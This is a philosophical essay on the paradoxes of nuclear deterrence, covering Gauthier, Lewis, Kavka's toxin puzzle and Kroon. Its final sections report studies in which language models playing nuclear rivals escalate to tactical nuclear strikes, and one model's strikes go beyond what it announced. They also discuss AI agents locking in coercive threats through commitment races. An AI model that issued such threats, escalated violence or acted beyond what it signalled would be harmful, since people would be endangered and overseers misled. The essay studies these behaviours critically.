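By 1994 Gauthier agreed that N's leader should not retaliate, though not for Lewis's reason. He still denied that people should judge each act only by its consequences. In another of his farming examples, a farmer's crops will ripen next week and his neighbour's a week later. Each would do better with the other's help. The neighbour will help first only if he believes the farmer will return the favour, and the farmer is a poor liar. The farmer is also about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so he will gain nothing by returning the help once he has received it. Gauthier thinks the farmer should still return it. He could get help only by sincerely promising to return it,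 and he is better off having made and kept that promise than he would have been harvesting alone.

Gauthier turns this into a general test. A past commitment gives someone a reason to act only if keeping it leaves her better off than if she had never made it. Assurances usually pass, because a person has to keep one only after it has brought her what she wanted. She has to carry out a threat only after it has not worked, so threats usually fail the test. If the farmer lets the lane fall into ruin because the neighbour still refuses to help, he ends up worse off than if he had made no threat and looked after the lane himself.

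Applied to the figures above, retaliating would leave N with 0. Had N never adopted the policy, it could have expected 0.86, and even an attack would have left it with 0.3. N's leader is worse off for having made a threat that she must now carry out, so on Gauthier's new view it no longer binds her. (The same test would tell someone who has won a large prize for intending to drink a mild poison to go ahead and drink it, since he is better off with the prize and the poison than with neither.)

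In the older argument, whether N's leader should retaliate depended on whether her threat was a good bet when she made it. Gauthier gives this up because the leader believed that threatening was her best option and, now that the threat has failed, knows that it wasn't. This is not entirely convincing, since losing a good bet doesn't show that it was a mistake to make it. But unlike the loser of an ordinary bet, who owes the winner money, N's leader owes the retaliation to nobody, and it is hard to see why a bet that was reasonable at the time should oblige her to add to her losses.

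Gauthier makes an exception for general policies. Suppose a firm's policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices has earned it $10 million over the years, and retaliating this time will cost it $2 million. The firm is still $8 million better off than it would have been without the policy, so it can rationally retaliate. But the exception does not cover what Gauthier calls an apocalyptic threat, which would require the person making it to bring utter disaster on herself if it failed. No earlier benefits could make up for that. A rational person who understands this cannot sincerely make the threat, even if it would protect her better than anything else.

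For a self-interested government, this fits a limited attack better than an all-out one, because after an all-out attack the disaster has already happened. But Gauthier allows that people's aims may include the good of others, and a leader who cares about the rival's citizens would count their deaths as part of the disaster.

This result is awkward for Gauthier, as he admits, because his account of rationality was supposed to help people achieve their aims. His position ends up close to Kavka's, in which a rational and good leader cannot form the intention that would save her country. Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, calls this kind of position agent-irrationalism, because it implies that anyone who has the intention must be irrational in some way. Kroon defends the opposite view, that a fully rational person can form the intention while knowing that it would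 be irrational to act on it.

### The wish for revenge

If a rational leader would not retaliate, her rival needs some other reason to fear her. Many people would expect her to retaliate out of anger. In *Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It* (2017), the political scientist Rose McDermott and two colleagues try to explain deterrence in this way. According to a Watson Institute (2017) notice about the article, they think that deterrence rests on an evolved emotional drive for revenge, and that earlier theories left this out.

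Experiments show that people like to punish those who have wronged them. *The Complicated Psychology of Revenge* (APS Observer, 2011) describes one published in 2004. Swiss researchers had people play a game in which they trusted a partner to share a pot of money, and some partners kept it all. The researchers then gave the victims a chance to punish the cheats and scanned the victims' brains for a minute while they thought about it. Activity rose in the caudate nucleus, which helps process rewards and also responds to cocaine and nicotine. The 2016 YouGov poll, in which most Britons said they would be prepared to retaliate, also suggests that ordinary people do not find a nuclear reply unthinkable.

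In the figures above, anger changes *u*, the value of an unanswered attack. Suppose it lowers *u* from 0.3 to −0.1. The leader then prefers to retaliate, which has a value of 0, and she doesn't need a commitment to make her do it. A rival who expects her to be angry has good reason to believe her threat. This may be why nuclear threats have seemed credible even though carrying them out would be pointless.

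The evidence is a much weaker guide to what an actual leader would do. Punishing a cheat over some money is very different from killing millions of people, and the researchers' subjects were angry at someone in particular. YouGov's respondents had not suffered an attack, and their quick answers to a questionnaire are a poor predictor of how they would respond to one. They may also have had motives other than revenge, such as preventing further attacks. Denis Healey, who might have had to make the decision, said he would not have retaliated.

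Evidence of this kind also cannot show that retaliation would be right. The caudate nucleus's response to cocaine does not justify taking the drug, and the pleasure people take in revenge does not justify a massacre either. Revenge in both the experiment and the play also falls on the wrongdoer, as when Macduff kills Macbeth rather than the families of Macbeth's soldiers.

### Someone who does right and would do wrong

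Lewis was more sympathetic to revenge than most moral philosophers. He thought it inseparable from things people rightly value, such as love of country. He doubted that anyone could love a country without making its enemies his own, or make them his enemies without being at all disposed to harm them. He could not bring himself to reproach an Afghan patriot, then fighting the Soviet army, for wanting to avenge his countrymen.

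But Lewis thought this could not excuse nuclear retaliation, because it would kill not only some of the people who had chosen to attack but also a vast number who had obeyed them out of fear and had no say in the decision. Lewis called these people the enemy's victims. He acknowledged that Soviet revenge against Americans would have been better aimed than American revenge against Russians, because the citizens of a democracy share some responsibility for what their government does. He added that it would still have killed infants. Lewis's point about the Soviet population doesn't depend on the claim that voting makes someone a fair target for a nuclear weapon, which few people would accept.

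Lewis then asked what to think of an officer who forms the intention to retaliate because this really is the best way to protect his country. The officer has done the right thing and deserves his country's gratitude, but he is now prepared to kill millions of people purely for revenge. Lewis concluded that he "does right and would do wrong". He does right by forming the intention, but would do wrong by acting on it if the attack came.

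Lewis declined to say whether such a man is good or bad overall. He thought only a God who had to send the whole man to heaven or hell would need a single verdict. He had taken the same view when the British philosopher Philippa Foot put to him the case of a conscientious Nazi who resists every temptation to neglect what he believes is his duty to kill Jews. Lewis would admire the Nazi's steadfastness, detest his belief about duty, and leave the overall judgment to God.

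This works well for the officer, because practical questions about him are usually narrower than whether he is good, such as whether to thank him, promote him, or let him near children. The people he protects can be grateful to him and still hope somebody would stop him if the attack came. Kroon denies that the intention shows even a partly corrupt character. But someone who would really give the order, knowing it could do no good, seems to have at least one terrible trait, however he acquired it.

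### What a commander could know

After solving the paradox to his satisfaction, Lewis argued that it had nothing to do with American policy. He compared it to a puzzle in which the devil offers to save seven other people's souls in return for yours. You would be a hero for accepting, and then a damned soul. Christians should reply, he thought, that the devil cannot buy or sell salvation, so nobody will ever face the choice. Similarly, he argued, nobody will ever have to decide whether to retaliate while knowing that retaliation would be useless.

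Lewis describes what a commander-in-chief would know after a large nuclear attack. He would know that there had been many explosions and roughly where some of them were. He would know little about their size, whether they had gone off in the air or on the ground, or which way the wind was carrying the fallout. He could only guess how many people would later die of plague, hunger or the collapse of the economy. He would not know whether he still had a country to defend. If he did, surrender might be the best way to save it, but so might a strike on the missiles that the enemy had not yet fired, or a limited reply that persuaded the enemy to stop. (A British prime minister writing a letter of last resort knows even less, because she must choose before there is an attack to assess.)

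A counterattack might therefore be right, in the sense that it was the best gamble on the evidence. Lewis illustrates this sense with someone who has locked up the only supply of an antitoxin during an epidemic and forgotten the combination. The right thing to do is look for a safecracker, even though dialling the correct number would be quicker. Lewis thinks American commanders intended to strike back only if it would be right in this sense, and only as hard as would be right. That intention conforms to the Wrongful Intentions Principle, because what they intended would not be wrong.

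Lewis also thinks that planning to strike only the enemy's remaining missiles provides "deterrence galore". Even such a limited strike would destroy a great deal besides the missiles, and the enemy would not want to lose the missiles either. The enemy also could not be sure that angry commanders would keep to their calm intentions. Lewis notes that the American arsenal of the late 1940s was tiny by later standards but still seemed enough to deter Stalin. If some officers did intend useless revenge, he would want them removed from their posts at once. They would have been wrong to form an intention that wasn't needed for deterrence, so there would be no paradox in their case either.

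Lewis's description of the commander's ignorance is persuasive, but ignorance alone does not justify a strike. Suppose that an attack on the enemy's remaining missiles would certainly kill 10 million people and had a 5% chance of preventing a second attack that would kill 50 million. On average, the strike would save 2.5 million lives, far fewer than it would take. Its chance of success would have to exceed 20% for it to save more lives than it took, and a commander as ignorant as Lewis describes could hardly know that the chance was that high. Lewis says only that a counterattack might well be right. If it almost never would be, his scrupulous commanders have almost no intention of retaliating, and they deter mainly because the enemy doesn't know this. Deterrence would then depend on uncertainty, as Bundy thought it did.

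Lewis's argument will not satisfy an absolutist either. Lewis holds that consequences settle what is right when enough is at stake, so a useful strike on a city could be permissible. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez consider such a strike murder, whether or not it is useful.

### The last threat

Kavka and Kenny both suggested to Lewis that a paradoxical threat must lie behind the reasonable ones. Kenny also made this objection to limited threats in general, arguing that the enemy would hold back only if it feared an all-out attack in return, which could only be revenge.

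Lewis agreed that such a reply could never be right, but hoped and believed that the United States did not intend it. A commander who had suffered an all-out attack could not know that it was all-out, so he would still be choosing a counterattack in the hope of saving something. If the United States did intend a useless massacre as a last resort, Lewis thought that this intention was wrong, because the fear of a counterattack meant to do some good was enough to restrain the enemy even during a nuclear war. He did not take the "massive attack options" in American war plans as proof of such an intention, since planners draw up more options than anyone expects to use, and the plans frighten an enemy whether or not anyone means to follow them.

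Kavka doubted that the milder intention would always be enough. In 1987 he discussed a policy he called Scrupulous Retaliation, which allows only limited strikes on military and economic targets far from cities. He accepted that it would deter cautious leaders like those in power at the time, but nuclear deterrence has to work every time, including against a future leader willing to gamble. Democracies were slow to recognize what Hitler was, and they might be just as slow to see that they needed a more frightening threat. If the milder policy made war more likely, it could increase the danger to the enemy's civilians. An enemy might also move its most valuable forces into cities to protect them.

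That last problem matters less for Lewis, who would allow strikes near cities if they were the best gamble. The worry about reckless leaders applies to both policies, and no evidence from the 1980s could settle it. Lewis relied on decades in which deterrence had not failed against opponents he considered cowardly, but Kavka was asking about an opponent who had not yet appeared.

They also disagreed about what it takes for a country to intend something. Kavka suggested that a group intends an act if it is able to do it, has plans for doing it, and would probably carry them out if the occasion arose. A group can meet these conditions even if none of its members wants to carry out the act. He imagined a country where everyone secretly opposes retaliation but would help carry it out because each believes the others expect it. On this account, Lewis can clear the United States of intending massive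 retaliation only if a commander under attack, with perhaps ten minutes to decide and a massive option ready to use, would be unlikely to choose it. Pointing out that a plan is not an intention is not enough.

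## The toxin puzzle compared with nuclear deterrence

Kavka and Lewis disagreed about what American commanders intended, but neither explained how a good and rational person could intend a useless massacre. Kavka had argued in 1978 that she couldn't. A nuclear example makes it hard to tell whether she is stopped by her conscience, her horror at the deaths or something about intentions in general. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) describes a case with the same difficulty but no war or victims. The puzzle came out of a conversation with the philosopher Tyler Burge about the deterrence paper.

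### A million dollars for an intention

An eccentric billionaire shows a man a vial of toxin that would make him painfully ill for a day but would not endanger his life or have any lasting effects. The billionaire will pay him a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, he intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner, which the man trusts completely, will detect whether he has the intention. If he passes the scan, the money will be in his account by ten in the morning, hours before he is due to drink the toxin, and he can keep it even if he changes his mind and doesn't drink.

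The man signs the contract, planning to take the money and leave the vial alone. Then he realizes that if he still plans this at midnight, he won't intend to drink. He decides that he had better drink the toxin, since a million dollars is worth a day's illness. But by tomorrow afternoon the money will either be in his account or not, and drinking the toxin can't change that. So he plans to form the intention tonight and drop it in the morning. Someone with that plan does not intend to drink, though he may intend to form that intention.

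His son, a Pentagon strategist, suggests that he give himself a new reason to drink. He could promise someone who would hold him to it, sign an agreement to give everything he owns to his least favourite political party if he doesn't drink, or hire a hitman to kill him if he doesn't. The contract forbids all such arrangements, as well as hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention or finding a way to forget the relevant facts. A promise to himself might work if he took pride in never breaking one, but he doesn't. Nor can he persuade himself that drinking brings the money, because he is the first to receive the offer and there are no earlier winners to study. As midnight approaches, he is gritting his teeth and muttering that he will drink the toxin.

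Kavka is puzzled that forming the intention should be so difficult, though he does not say whether the man succeeds. People form intentions to do simple things all day, and this man has an enormous incentive to form one. He isn't too afraid of the illness, since he would gladly suffer it for the money. But the million dollars gives him a reason only to intend to drink the toxin, so he has no reason to drink it. Usually the same reason supports both the intention and the act. A bad tooth, for example, gives a woman a reason both to intend to see the dentist on Tuesday and to go.

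Kavka concludes that an intention is a disposition to act, based on something the person values about the act or its possible consequences, and not a command that people can give themselves at the right moment. Anscombe made a similar complaint about the theologians who thought a servant could direct his intention at will. People can't intend whatever they like, because their reasons for acting limit what they can intend, just as evidence limits what they can believe. If this is right, raising the prize to a billion dollars wouldn't make the intention any easier to form, because the extra money would still not be a reason to drink.

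The leader of Kavka's nation N has the same problem. She has excellent reasons to intend to retaliate, but they will not be reasons to retaliate once the attack has happened. The toxin puzzle shows that her difficulty does not come only from her moral goodness, since a completely selfish man has it too.

In 1987 Kavka used the puzzle against Gauthier's original view that it is rational to carry out any intention that it was rational to form. Kavka thinks that if the man somehow formed the intention and banked the money, it would plainly be irrational for him to drink the toxin afterwards. This example is a little awkward for Kavka, who doubts that a fully rational man could form the intention. But his argument requires only that the intention would be worth having, even if the man could get it only by becoming less rational. On Gauthier's later view, the man should drink the toxin but N's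 leader should not retaliate. If Gauthier's later view is right, the toxin puzzle is a poor model of deterrence.

### What changes when the act is retaliation

Deterrence is easier than the toxin puzzle in one respect, because a government is free to make side bets. It can stake its reputation on a threat, sign treaties with allies or install a machine that retaliates automatically. Kavka's leader, who has herself re-educated until she wants revenge, is doing roughly what the man in the toxin puzzle would do by hiring a hypnotist. But most ordinary side bets need someone to enforce them, and after an all-out attack there may be nobody left. If a leader promised voters that she would avenge them, for example, none may survive to hold her to it. She may then have to rely on more drastic methods, which either take the decision away from her or change the kind of person she is.

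The perfect scanner stops the man from bluffing, whereas N's rival has only spies and guesswork. Wapner (2024) examines a version of the puzzle with a fallible lie detector, and reports that real ones correctly identify both true and false statements about 70 to 80% of the time. At 75%, a man who falsely says that he intends to drink will get the money one time in four, so he gains $250,000 on average without getting ill. A man who has the intention will get the money three times in four, so the intention is still worth an extra $500,000. It becomes worthless only when the detector does no better than chance. An enemy guessing what is in a British prime minister's letter is in much the same position. Fallible detection therefore makes the deterrent case easier, because a leader may not need the intention, but it doesn't help her form the intention if she does need it.

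Another difference makes the deterrent case harder. The man is already a millionaire when he decides whether to drink, but N's leader decides whether to retaliate after her intention has failed to prevent the attack. Kavka would say this doesn't matter, because in both cases the act comes too late to affect what the intention was meant to achieve. Yet the man might feel he owes the billionaire a day's illness in return for the money, and this feeling could help him form the intention. N's leader has received nothing that could make her feel a similar obligation. Gauthier's later view treats the two cases differently for the same reason.

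The two cases differ even more in the harm that acting on the intention would do. Drinking the toxin would be foolish but not wicked, because it hurts only the person who drinks it. The Wrongful Intentions Principle (WIP) therefore doesn't apply, and the puzzle can't refute it. At most, the puzzle refutes the corresponding principle about rationality. Kavka thinks that the moral and rational paradoxes should have parallel solutions, at least where the leader isn't interested in revenge and knows that the reasons against retaliating will outweigh the reasons for it. A defender of WIP need not agree, since many people think it forbidden to intend murder for any price, while hardly anyone objects to intending something foolish for a million dollars. In a moral version of the puzzle, the billionaire would build a children's hospital if the man intended at midnight to slip the toxin into a stranger's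 lunch. But people would disagree about whether it was right to form that intention as much as they do about deterrence, and the toxin puzzle provides no new argument for either side.

For a good leader, the scale of the killing makes the intention much harder to form. A stubborn man might bring himself to intend to be sick for a day, but the leader would have to intend the deaths of millions. A leader who cares nothing for foreigners may find it easier to intend their deaths than the man finds it to intend his own illness, which he will certainly mind.

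A leader under attack may also have new reasons to retaliate, whereas drinking the toxin can do the man no good, whatever happens overnight. Like the commander Lewis described, she might hope to limit further damage. If she expects to have such reasons, she can rationally intend to act on them. *Devil's bargains and the real world* points out that there is then no paradox, even if she created the reasons herself by staking her reputation on the threat. These reasons make it much easier to form an intention to retaliate, but she would intend to do so only if retaliation seemed likely to do some good.

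Kavka warns against exaggerating this point. People are used to forms of deterrence that go on indefinitely, such as criminal punishment, where carrying out one threat makes the next more credible, so they may unconsciously assume that retaliation always has some use. The toxin puzzle would change in a similar way if the billionaire came back every week, because the man might drink today's toxin to become the sort of person who can pass next week's scan. But the original offer is made only once, and an attack that leaves nothing to protect also happens only once.

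### A one-in-a-thousand toxin

The man expects to face the vial within hours, whereas N's leader expects never to have to decide whether to retaliate. This difference seems to make her intention easier to form. A variant of the offer can test this. At noon tomorrow, a machine will draw one of a thousand numbered balls. The billionaire will pay the million at ten tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, the man intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon should ball 1 be drawn. Suppose that avoiding the illness is worth $5,000 to him.

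| | Original offer | One-in-a-thousand offer |
|---|---|---|
| Prize for the intention | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Chance that the time to drink will come | 100% | 0.1% |
| Expected cost of a certain readiness to drink | $5,000 | $5 |
| Cost of drinking when the time comes | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Benefit of drinking when the time comes | None | None |

The long odds make the intention an even better bargain, since the expected cost of having it is now only $5, but they don't make it any easier to form rationally. It was already a bargain in the original offer, and that didn't help the man form it. He can see at midnight that if ball number 1 comes up, he will have the same reason not to drink as before and still no reason to drink. By Kavka's argument, a rational person can't conditionally intend to do something he recognizes he would have conclusive reasons not to do if the condition came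 about.

The conditional intention does seem easier to form, probably because the man no longer has to think very hard about it. In the original offer, he has to ask himself whether he will really drink before he can plan his afternoon, whereas in the variant he can say "Of course I'd drink it" and leave it at that. People often make generous promises in this way, such as telling a healthy cousin that he can have one of their kidneys if he ever needs it. But if the man would change his mind as soon as he thought about it properly, a scanner that detects real intentions should not register one. Kavka allows that when someone is certain that a condition will never arise, what he says he would do may be too "idle" to count as an intention, and may be closer to a fantasy. The man in the variant can't be certain, because the condition has a one in a thousand chance of arising, but the intention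 may feel easy to form partly because he hasn't quite formed it.

Kavka's argument that the leader would be right to form the intention depends on an attack being unlikely. His assumption about high stakes applies only if there is at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. An unconditional intention to kill an innocent person tomorrow would normally fail this condition, however much good the intention did overnight. N's intention meets it only because an attack is unlikely once N has the intention. The low probability does not affect Kavka's other argument, that a good and rational leader cannot form the intention.

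The variant still differs from deterrence because the man gets the money before the draw. The billionaire could instead hold the draw first and cancel the prize if ball number 1 came up. The man would then have to drink only if his intention had earned him nothing, so drinking would leave him ill and no richer. Under Gauthier's later test, he should drink in the other two versions but not in this one. Kavka's answer is the same in all three. This version seems to me to support Kavka, because almost no one would feel any pull towards drinking. This suggests that any pull people feel in the original comes from having accepted the money, not from having had the intention.

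(One gap remains. The man's intention has no effect on which ball comes up, whereas N's intention makes an attack less likely. This is a further reason to have the intention, but once an attack has happened it is no reason to retaliate.)

### Kroon's angry leader

If Kavka is right about the variant, a rational leader can't resolve her difficulty by pointing out that she will probably never have to act. Kroon thinks she can resolve it another way. He assumes, as Kavka does, that threatening retaliation is by far the best policy and that retaliating would be pointless. He then examines several arguments that no fully rational person could intend to retaliate.

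One of these arguments is that rational people are disposed to act rationally, while someone who intends useless retaliation is disposed to act irrationally. Kroon answers that dispositions allow exceptions. A glass is fragile even if, in some very unusual conditions, striking it would change its chemistry and stop it from shattering. Likewise, a woman who would behave irrationally if she developed Alzheimer's disease can still be rational today.

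Kroon's example of a woman called Smith shows that a rational person can choose to keep a dangerous disposition, even one that could make her irrational later. Smith would become psychotic if her enemies did a certain thing to her, with disastrous consequences for them. They know this and leave her alone, so she sensibly refuses treatment that might cure her. As Kroon admits, the example doesn't show that a rational person can have the corresponding intention, because Smith doesn't now intend what she would do when psychotic.

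Another argument is that a rational leader is entitled to expect to behave rationally. She should therefore expect not to retaliate, and nobody can seriously intend what she expects not to do. Kroon replies that this assumes her rationality would survive the attack. A nuclear attack would destroy much of the world she knows, so she may have good reason to doubt that she would still think clearly.

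The argument Kroon takes most seriously is close to Kavka's. To decide what she would do after an attack, the leader has to imagine the attack and reason from what she cares about now. She will see that retaliating would only add to the misery, so she will decide against it. Kroon objects that this leaves out her emotions. When she imagines her country in ruins after everything she did to prevent it, she becomes angry and imagines choosing revenge, even though she knows it would be irrational. Her anger comes from her attachment to her country, so unlike Kavka's self-corrupting leader, she doesn't have to acquire new values. She keeps the weapons ready and the launch procedure simple enough for an angry person to use, and her rival, who understands how people react to such things, has good reason to be afraid.

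This method would not help the man with the toxin. Imagining tomorrow afternoon might make him queasy, but neither that nor imagining that ball number 1 had come up would make him want to drink. If Kroon is right, a rational person can form the deterrent intention more easily than the toxin intention because nuclear attacks make people angry, unlike the draw of a numbered ball. The conditional form of the deterrent intention matters only because it gives the leader something to imagine.

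Kroon also argues that people sometimes form unconditional intentions without much reason to do what they intend. For example, someone might decide to do twenty push-ups every morning to prove his determination, not for his health. This is true, but there is also little reason not to do push-ups, whereas the person in the toxin puzzle has a strong reason not to drink the toxin.

### Imagined anger and real retaliation

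The anger a leader feels when she imagines an attack may be a poor guide to what she would do in a real one. People watching a violent film often feel courage they would lack in a real fight. Kroon considers this a serious difficulty, especially for a state that promises to protect its allies. An American president could feel less anger when imagining a Soviet attack on Western Europe than when imagining one on the United States. Kroon thinks this was always the problem with the American promise to deter a nuclear attack on Europe. He believes anger is a more reliable guide when the leader imagines the destruction of her own country.

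Kroon thinks that if the attack does come, a truly rational leader will decide not to retaliate after all. A leader who does retaliate will have acted irrationally, although she may have had the same intention as another leader who counts as fully rational because her country was never attacked. Kroon accepts that the leader who retaliates is simply unlucky, and compares this to moral luck, the idea that events outside people's control can affect how they should be judged.

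Daniel Farrell had already argued against this in a 1992 paper that Kroon quotes. He held that a person who merely intends to do what she knows to be irrational has the same willingness to do it as a person who actually does it. Kroon replies that Farrell overlooks how imagining the condition can affect someone who forms a conditional intention. Farrell's argument seems stronger here, because Kroon's reply explains how a leader might come to have the intention but not why her rationality should depend on what another government decides to do.

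Farrell returned to the subject in *A New Paradox of Deterrence* (1998), a chapter in *Rational commitment and social justice*, edited by Coleman and Morris. The book is a collection of essays for Kavka and also has three chapters on the toxin puzzle. Farrell thinks that Kavka was right about the paradoxes in some respects and may have been wrong in others. Kavka had concluded that his bridge principles have exceptions. The toxin puzzle similarly suggests that a good reason to intend something is usually, but not always, a good reason to do it.

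It is also doubtful whether Kroon's leader intends to retaliate. A man may know that he will shout at his brother at Christmas, because he always does, without intending to shout. He may even make it more likely by leaving whisky within reach. The leader's attitude to her own anger seems similar. She knows that it might take over, can see why it would, and finds it useful that her rival can see this too. In *Devil's bargains and the real world*, Lewis had listed the fear of "uncontrolled rage" as one way to deter without intending to retaliate.

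Kroon's fallback answer is that the leader's state of mind can support a serious threat even if it isn't a rational intention. The threat would resemble Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance, except that she has planned for her anger instead of letting events get out of control. This is more convincing than the claim that she has a rational intention. But if planned anger is enough to deter, N doesn't need the intention to retaliate and is not in a special deterrent situation. Kavka's paradox then doesn't arise for N, and his argument that a rational person can't have the intention remains unanswered.

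Kroon thinks that morally good leaders can use their anger in the same way, since they are as likely as anyone to want revenge after a terrible attack. But the leader's anger lasts only while she pictures her own country's dead. If she pictured the people in the enemy's cities, including the children, just as vividly, she might no longer want to retaliate, even in imagination. To keep the anger that deters her rival, she would have to avoid thinking about the people it threatens, which a good person would find difficult.

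## Language models in simulated nuclear crises, and threats by AI agents

Kroon's leader deters her rival with anger that the rival can recognize and fear. An artificial agent may have no anger, but its developer might be able to make it carry out its threats anyway. Nobody has tried this with nuclear weapons, but researchers have used simulations to test how existing AI systems make and respond to nuclear threats.

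### Twenty-one simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three large language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games against each other and against copies of themselves, totaling 329 turns. The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a race for minerals, a standoff like the one over Berlin, and a crisis in which each side feared a first strike. Twelve games had a deadline.

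In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a signal and an action. In the signal, it said what it was going to do, and could make a conditional threat. It chose the action it actually took from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Both sides moved at the same time and then saw each other's signals and actions, so a model could learn whether its opponent kept its word. The program also simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a nuclear-level action with a more violent one, and told only the side responsible.

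Nuclear threats rarely worked. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which ranged from raising the possibility of nuclear use to using nuclear weapons. They de-escalated 18% of the time once a model had reached the level of tactical nuclear use, though an appendix, which counts 28 such turns, gives 14%. Explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that" had a similar success rate, with opponents de-escalating after 77 of 285 (27%). Signals alone had little effect. In the few cases where deterrence succeeded, the threatening side had already shown by its actions that it would follow through.

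GPT-5.2 made 241 of those 285 threats. It usually held back in games without a deadline, and lost all four that it played against other models. It won six of the eight games with a deadline. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns, then on the 19th chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out nuclear war. Claude usually kept its word when the stakes were low, but most of its more violent actions went further than it had announced, which is almost the reverse of bluffing.

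### What the games can show

The rules encouraged escalation. The side that took the more violent action gained territory, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. A threat to destroy cities counted in full only after either side had used a nuclear weapon. Since victory depended on territory, a model gained nothing by sparing civilians. It is therefore not very surprising that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, or that no model chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

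The 25% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often opponents de-escalated after ordinary moves. Every game began with one side already pressing for advantage. Deterrence is most successful when the rival never starts a crisis, and a simulation that begins with a crisis leaves out those successes. The models mostly had to make an opponent stop, which Schelling considered harder than deterring one from starting.

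For the same reason, the finding about credibility does little to help Kavka's nation N. A state can fire a tactical weapon to show that it is willing to, but it can't build a reputation for all-out retaliation by carrying it out.

The games show how these models behaved under these rules, and that a model that is restrained in one setting may not be in another. Someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without deadlines would have thought it far more cautious than it was. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding and that newer versions would soon replace the models. All three companies have since released newer models.

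### A benchmark with a different answer

Six months later, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reported much more restraint. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which real country was making the decision, and in the escalation scenarios they sometimes added sentences about a threat to that country's survival and the option of a nuclear strike. Eight models answered each version five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

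In the escalation scenarios, the models chose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. Each model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers and a nuclear threat in between 8% and 22%, depending on the model. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. The added sentences made less difference, raising the rate by at most eight percentage points.

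The two studies seem to disagree about the nuclear taboo, the norm against using nuclear weapons that has held since 1945. Payne found that it did nothing to stop the models, whereas Jensen and colleagues considered their results consistent with it. Some of the difference arises because Payne counted whole games, while Jensen and colleagues counted single decisions. An average game had about 16 turns and about 31 decisions. If each decision independently had a 2% chance of being nuclear use, someone would use a nuclear weapon in 47% of games. The rest of the difference probably comes from the games' rules, deadlines and opponents who hit back, none of which Jensen and colleagues' benchmark had.

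In both studies, models made threats far more readily than they carried out the worst ones, and they differed a great deal from one another. Neither study shows that models are more or less dangerous than people. The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, and choosing from a list in a single turn is not much like advising a president.

### When a rival can inspect the threatener

Researchers can test what a language model does after a simulated attack, and repeat the test a thousand times, which nobody can do with N's leader. A rival with a copy of the model could do the same. But Jensen and colleagues found that all five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A rival who tested such a model might learn only that it would retaliate about half the time. That disposition would be closer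 to Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance than to an intention to retaliate.

Future agents may be more consistent and easier to inspect. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), which the Effective Altruism Foundation published as a series of posts, is a research agenda on how such agents might come into conflict. It starts from the problem that a rational agent has no reason to carry out a costly one-off threat once the threat has failed. Clifton suggests that AI systems might get round this by reading one another's code, modifying themselves or building elaborate commitment devices.

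A simple example is a program for the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. The game theorist Tennenholtz imagined players who submit programs that can read each other. One program cooperates if the other is an exact copy of it and betrays it otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate, and neither can gain by switching to a different one. The program contains a conditional threat, which works because the other side can see that the threat is sincere.

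This is close to the toxin puzzle, with code inspection in place of the brain scanner. The man with the vial could neither fool the scanner nor talk himself into the intention, but a programmer can write the disposition into an agent. The agent could then do for N's leader what a retaliation machine would. If rivals can inspect agents, bluffs will fail more often, so more threats will meet Kavka's condition that only a sincere threat is likely to deter. But Clifton asks whether AI might make credibility harder to establish, since these systems lack the signs of anger that evolution gave people and may be hard to interpret.

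### Commitment races

If commitments are easy to make and verify, making them first is an advantage. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that agents who care only about future consequences will want to commit as soon as possible. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat, because by then giving in is its best option. It also threatens anyone it expects to give in. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins because the other has to swerve. But if both throw out their wheels before seeing what the other has done, they crash.

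Agents can also get into this position while trying to be fair. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. They calculate fair shares slightly differently, so each regards the other's reasonable demand as bullying, and they end up at war. In a simpler case from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies such conflicts, two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource and discover too late that the other has done the same.

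The race undermines an assumption in the argument for N's intention, which is that the rival learns of it in time to be deterred. Suppose there is a probability *k* that the rival has already fixed its policy and can't respond. N's intention then leaves the chance of attack at 10%, and since an attack followed by retaliation kills 200 million, the expected toll is 20 million. Otherwise it is 2 million, as before. The expected toll from forming the intention, in millions, is

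(1 − *k*) × 2 + *k* × 20 = 2 + 18*k*.

Without the intention, the figure is 10 million, so N should form the intention only if *k* is below about 44%. An agent that commits before it knows anything about its rival is likely to get this wrong.

One reply to Kokotajlo is that sensible agents won't reward others for committing first. Suppose two agents have to divide $10, and one announces that it will take $6 or leave both with nothing. The other can accept with a probability just under five in six. The first then expects slightly less than $5, so it would have done better to propose an even split. But this policy is itself a deterrent threat with the same structure as N's, although it harms no outsider. Whenever the second agent refuses, it gives up $4 only because its readiness to refuse was supposed to prevent the demand.

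Whether this kind of policy works in general is still an open question. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post about artificial superintelligence, has a note added in April 2025 about a "potentially fatal flaw" in its argument.

### Making the threat harmless

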